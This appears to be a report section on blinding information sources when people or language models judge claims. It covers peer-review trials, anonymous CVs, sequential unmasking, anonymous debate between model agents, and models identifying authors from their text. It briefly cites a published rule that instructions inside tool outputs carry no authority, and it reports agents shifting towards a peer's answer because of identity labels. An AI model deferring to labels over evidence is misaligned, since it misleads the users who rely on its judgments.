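### When hiding the source still helps

A developer has the clearest reason to hide a source when the model misuses it. The test in the previous section can show this misuse, but the developer also has to compare the harm it does with the value of knowing the source. In the bridge example, hiding the sources helps a model that trusts the less reliable one more, but hurts a model that slightly underrates the agency and still follows it. Telling a model to ignore the label is not a safe substitute, since that instruction made Luna discard most reports in the urn game.

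Hiding the source also makes sense when the task is to rate a piece of work rather than decide whether its claims are true. Knowing the author's nationality can't improve a judgment of an essay's structure, and hiding it might make the marking fairer.

A model should judge a claim without knowing its source when another part of the process accounts for the source. Suppose an author's record justifies multiplying the odds that a result is sound by 4, which raises a 50% chance to 80%. If two reviewers and an editor each apply this factor, they multiply the odds by 64 and reach 98%. The reviewers should therefore work without knowing who the author is, so that only the editor counts the record.

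Finally, hiding the source can keep several judgments independent. If three models are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict will be right about 90% of the time. If all three instead rely on the author's reputation, and it is also right 80% of the time, they will make the same mistakes, and their majority will be right no more often than a single model.

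### Trials in peer review

Scientific journals have tested blinding on people for decades. In *single-blind* review, the reviewers know who wrote a paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In *double-blind* review, neither side knows who the other is.

*The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) reports an experiment in which the American Economic Review randomly assigned 1,498 papers to double-blind or single-blind review between 1987 and 1989. Under double-blind review, reviewers were more critical and the journal accepted fewer papers. Blinding had little effect on authors at top-ranked or low-ranked universities. Authors at universities in between did better when reviewers knew who they were, as did foreign authors and those outside academia. Blinding therefore did not simply shift acceptances from famous institutions to obscure ones.

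*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a computer science conference. Four reviewers judged each paper, and only two of them could see the authors' names. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. For a paper that would otherwise have had a 50% chance of a positive review, these figures imply chances of 62%, 61% and 68%.

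Reviewers who saw the names also offered to review 22% fewer papers, and their offers favoured papers from top institutions. This complicates the comparison, because one group of reviewers may have ended up with papers that suited them better. *The role of author identities in peer review* also refers to published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

The largest effects come from a study of a single finance paper. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a manuscript by Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited about 3,300 people to review it. The table covers the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so an author's name could not have influenced their decision to take part.

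| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

The odds that a reviewer would not recommend rejection were 3.2 times as high with Smith's name on the paper as with no name, and half as high with Inoua's. Some difference could be reasonable, because reviewers have to take parts of a paper on trust and Smith has a long record. But reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper's organisation and its figures and tables higher. They could judge these for themselves, so his reputation apparently influenced ratings to which it was irrelevant.

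Other reviewers learned the author's name from the invitation. Those who agreed to review Inoua's paper judged it less harshly than those who discovered his name later, and not significantly more harshly than those who saw no name. The harm from showing a name can therefore depend on who agrees to review. The study used only one manuscript, so it can't show how large the effect would be for a typical paper.

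These trials show that names change reviewers' judgments, but not whether blind judgments are more accurate. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment led by Tim Pleskac, comes closer to answering that question. It compared both systems on 530 conference submissions and found that their ratings predicted eventual publication about equally well. Publication is an imperfect measure of quality because journals may also favour well-known authors. But the reviewers who saw names did no better even though this bias should have given them an advantage.

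Blinding did not remove every group difference in that study. Single-blind reviewers favoured more senior co-authors and rated papers with Asian first authors lower than those with white first authors. But male first authors got slightly higher ratings under both systems, with a larger advantage in double-blind review. The two systems agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions, partly because reviewers are inconsistent in general, which hiding names can't correct.

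### When anonymity hurts the people it should protect

In an experiment run by the French public employment service, firms that chose to take part were randomly assigned to receive applicants' CVs with or without names. Hiding names was meant to help minority candidates, but *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports that it made these firms less likely to interview and hire them.

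One of their two explanations is that the firms chose to take part. Firms that volunteer are probably more willing than average to hire minority candidates, and anonymity stops them from favouring those candidates. The firms most likely to discriminate may have stayed out, so the results do not show what anonymous CVs would do at those firms.

The other explanation is that a name can change how employers interpret the rest of a CV. Employers who know that a candidate belongs to a minority may be more forgiving of a weak point, perhaps because they know the candidate has had fewer opportunities. Without the name, they treat the weakness as they would anyone else's.

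In an invented example, 60% of unsuitable applicants have a year without work on their CV. So do 30% of suitable majority applicants and 50% of suitable minority applicants, who find it harder to get jobs. An employer who initially gives each applicant a 50% chance of being suitable should lower that estimate after seeing such a gap, to 33% for a majority applicant but only to 45% for a minority applicant. If the CVs have no names and one applicant in five belongs to a minority, the estimate for anyone with a gap should be 36%. The employer has then used the available evidence correctly, but suitable minority applicants with a gap are worse off than if their group were known.

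A model that screens CVs could have the same problem. Before hiding names, its developer should compare how the model interprets gaps, grades and test scores when names are shown and when they are hidden. Showing the relevant circumstances, such as the reason for a gap, may be better than either showing or hiding the name.

### Judge first, then reveal the source

*Sequential unmasking* is a procedure that allows forensic scientists to use information without letting it affect their first judgment. A DNA sample from a crime scene can be faint or mixed, and an analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may read the unclear parts as a match. Under sequential unmasking, the analyst interprets the sample first, records the result and only then sees the suspect's profile. If the analyst later changes the interpretation, the record makes the change visible.

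A language model could do something similar in two passes:

1. In one conversation, the model sees the text without the source and gives a score or probability with its reasons. A program saves the answer.
2. In a new conversation, the model sees the text, the saved answer and the source's track record, and gives a revised probability. The program saves this too.

Suppose the model finds a claim 40% likely in the first pass and then learns that the source is right 80% of the time on such claims. If the source's errors are independent of the model's, the probability should rise to 73%. If the model raises it to 95% instead, it is treating the source as if it were right 97% of the time. The developer can detect this overweighting because the program saved the first answer. When the track record is a simple percentage, the program can also calculate the update with Bayes' rule, so the model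 never has to see the source's name.

A model can usually judge an essay or a proof without knowing its source. A bare factual claim, such as "the bridge is closed", contains no argument to assess, so without the source the model can only report its prior. A model also needs the source to understand some texts. If it doesn't know that an article comes from a satirical website, it may take a joke for a false report.

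When the task is to assess the source, the model should reverse the order and judge the source before seeing the claim, so that the claim can't distort its judgment. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues had models describe their peers based on earlier rounds before seeing the peers' current answers.

### Anonymous debate between agents

Developers sometimes have several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and try again. Each copy, or agent, usually sees which answer was its own. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested what happens when the prompt leaves this information out. The study used five small or medium-sized models from 2025 or earlier, with five agents in each debate. Each agent saw its own previous answer and that of one peer.

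When an agent and its peer gave different answers, the researchers measured how often the agent adopted the peer's answer and how often it kept its own. On medical questions, Qwen2.5 32B adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without the labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. Across 20 combinations of models and question sets, the labels shifted agents towards the peer's answer in 18 and towards their own in 2.

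In this experiment, an ideal agent would have no reason to prefer either label. The agents were copies of the same model, so the peer was as reliable as the agent itself. Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief in each answer as a number, and each answer the agent reads adds to it. Let a₁ and a₂ be the numbers for its own answer and the peer's before the agent reads them, w₁ and w₂ the weights it gives each source, and T the total for all answers afterwards. The probability of adopting the peer's answer minus that of keeping its own is then

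[(a₂ − a₁) + (w₂ − w₁)] / T.

The first bracket is about the answers themselves, and the second is the effect of the labels. Removing the labels should make the two weights equal.

However, the labelled prompt always put the agent's own answer first, while the anonymous prompt put the two answers in random order. Some of the effect that Choi and colleagues attribute to identity could therefore come from the order. Testing a labelled prompt with random order would separate the two effects.

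Anonymity improved the agents' changes of mind on average. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5 32B abandoned a correct answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often when labels were removed, and corrected its own mistake after seeing a right answer only 15% less often. Yet debate accuracy stayed about the same in the three models for which the researchers reported it. Their mathematical account predicts this for agents with the same beliefs, because removing labels gives them no new evidence about the question. Anonymity may make it easier to see why a group reached an answer, but a developer should not expect it to make the answer more accurate.

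Hiding the source of a claim could reduce accuracy if some agents really know more. Choi and colleagues tested for this by telling one agent that it was a doctor and another that it was a general assistant. Without these labels, other agents followed each of them a third less often. But both got about 80% of the medical questions right, so hiding the labels did not hide any difference in expertise. When models with different track records debate, those records should remain visible even if the models' names are hidden.

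### Models that recognise the author

Blinding works only if the judge can't tell who wrote the text. According to Tomkins and colleagues, the American Economic Association ended double-blind review in 2011, partly because it was hard to keep authors anonymous. Today's models are much better than human reviewers at recognising writers.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models single texts and asked who had written them, without web access or a list of candidates. One set contained 15,136 reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%.

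The models mostly recognised people whose writing they had probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it said it knew very well, and for none by people it said it did not know. Opus 5.5 did not identify the author of any of the 91 stories by writers it didn't know.

A paper's subject can reveal its authors even without distinctive writing. For 34 recent papers on language processing, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 12% of the time from five topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Removing the authors' names from such a paper may hide very little. Removing references to the writer's own work is an obvious next step, since Fable 5.2 identified reviewers 80% of the time when their public reviews cited their own work and 17% when they did not.

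Paraphrasing a text sometimes makes its author harder to identify. When Gemini 4 Argon paraphrased reviews by the researchers and their colleagues, the share that Argon and Opus 5.5 could match to their authors fell from about 41% to 15%. For papers, Opus 5.5's rate fell only from 35% to 31%. Paraphrasing also changes the style, so it is unsuitable when the model has to judge style.

Hiding authors' names could still help little-known authors even if reviewers sometimes recognise who wrote a paper. In Huber and colleagues' trial, reviewers recommended rejection 43 percentage points more often when the paper carried the little-known Inoua's name than when it carried the well-known Smith's. If reviewers had seen no name and recognised Smith's writing but not Inoua's, the gap would have been 26 points. But a model could also infer that an author it doesn't recognise is little-known. If it recognises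 76% of well-known authors and no little-known ones, and the two groups submit equally often, an author it doesn't recognise has an 81% chance of being little-known.

Desai and colleagues asked the models to identify the authors, so their results do not show whether a model identifies an author when it is only asked for a mark, or whether recognition would change the mark. A developer can investigate this by saving the blind mark and then asking the model in a separate conversation who wrote the text. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when its stated confidence was at least 25%. If the model confidently names the right author, the developer should not count the mark as blind.

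The same problem affects debates between AI systems. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In a debate between those companies' models, the participants may therefore be able to tell which company made their opponent, even if the names are hidden.

### Which tasks should be blind?

Whether to withhold a claim's source depends on what the model has to judge and how much of that the text contains. The table gives a reasonable default for each kind of task.

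| Task | First judgment | What to reveal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a proof or marking an essay | Blind | Usually nothing |
| Weighing an eyewitness or factual report | With the source's record and circumstances | The name, only if it adds something relevant |
| Answering from web pages | Blind, for the quality of each page's evidence | The site's record on the subject, and whether it copied another site |
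| Rating an opinion | Blind | The speaker's expertise, if the opinion depends on facts |
| Reviewing an empirical paper | Blind, for the reasoning and methods | The authors' record of reliable data, and any conflicts of interest |

Proofs are the simplest case because the author's authority matters little once the argument is known to be valid. But a model that is bad at checking proofs benefits more from knowing whether the author is usually right. It should still record its own verdict before learning who the author is, so that a user can see how much of the final confidence comes from the mathematics. A model marking essays rarely needs to know who wrote them, unless the marking rules make allowances for some writers, such as those working in a second language. It can then apply those rules in a separate step.

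A model needs information about the witness to judge an eyewitness report because it can't observe the event itself. The relevant facts are where the witness stood, how good the light was and whether the witness has a reason to lie. Race and nationality don't help establish any of these. In the gas leak example, the city could give its model each caller's record of past reports and leave out the caller's name and group.

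Hiding a website's name would prevent a model from choosing a shop merely because it is famous, but the name can still be useful when a listing leaves out the price. The model could first compare the information on the pages, then use the sites' track records only for what remains uncertain. It also needs to check where the pages got their information, since three copies of one report should count only once.

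Opinions often mix values with facts. A model rating how well an author argues for Taiwan's independence doesn't need the author's nationality. If the argument relies on a prediction about what the Chinese army will do, the author's forecasting record is relevant to that prediction, but not to the rest of the argument. If the task is to report who holds which view, the model needs the names.

Empirical papers need both kinds of judgment, because a reviewer can check the reasoning blind but has to take the data partly on trust. How often other teams have reproduced the authors' results would be a much better guide to the data than the name of their university. The model should give separate verdicts on the reasoning and the data. Otherwise, trust in the laboratory could raise the mark for the reasoning, much as Smith's name raised the ratings for his paper's organisation.

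### Developers' rules and the law

Anthropic's constitution mostly leaves source weighting to Claude's judgment. Its advice on programming tools and low-quality websites, mentioned earlier, is consistent with the argument for using good information about sources, but it gives no procedure for deciding when to hide them.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, mainly covers whose instructions a model should follow rather than how it should judge claims. In the 2025 versions, quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information. A source without this authority can still be reliable. For example, a driver's model need not follow instructions on a road agency's web page, but the page may still be the best evidence that a bridge is closed.

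The European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk the systems that police and prosecutors use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. It does the same for systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including by assessing the reliability of evidence. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

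Having such systems judge evidence both before and after learning whose it is would support both the logging and the oversight, though the Act does not require it. If a model rated an asylum seeker's account 70% likely to be true before learning the applicant's nationality and 40% likely after, an official could see the drop and ask what information about that country justified it.
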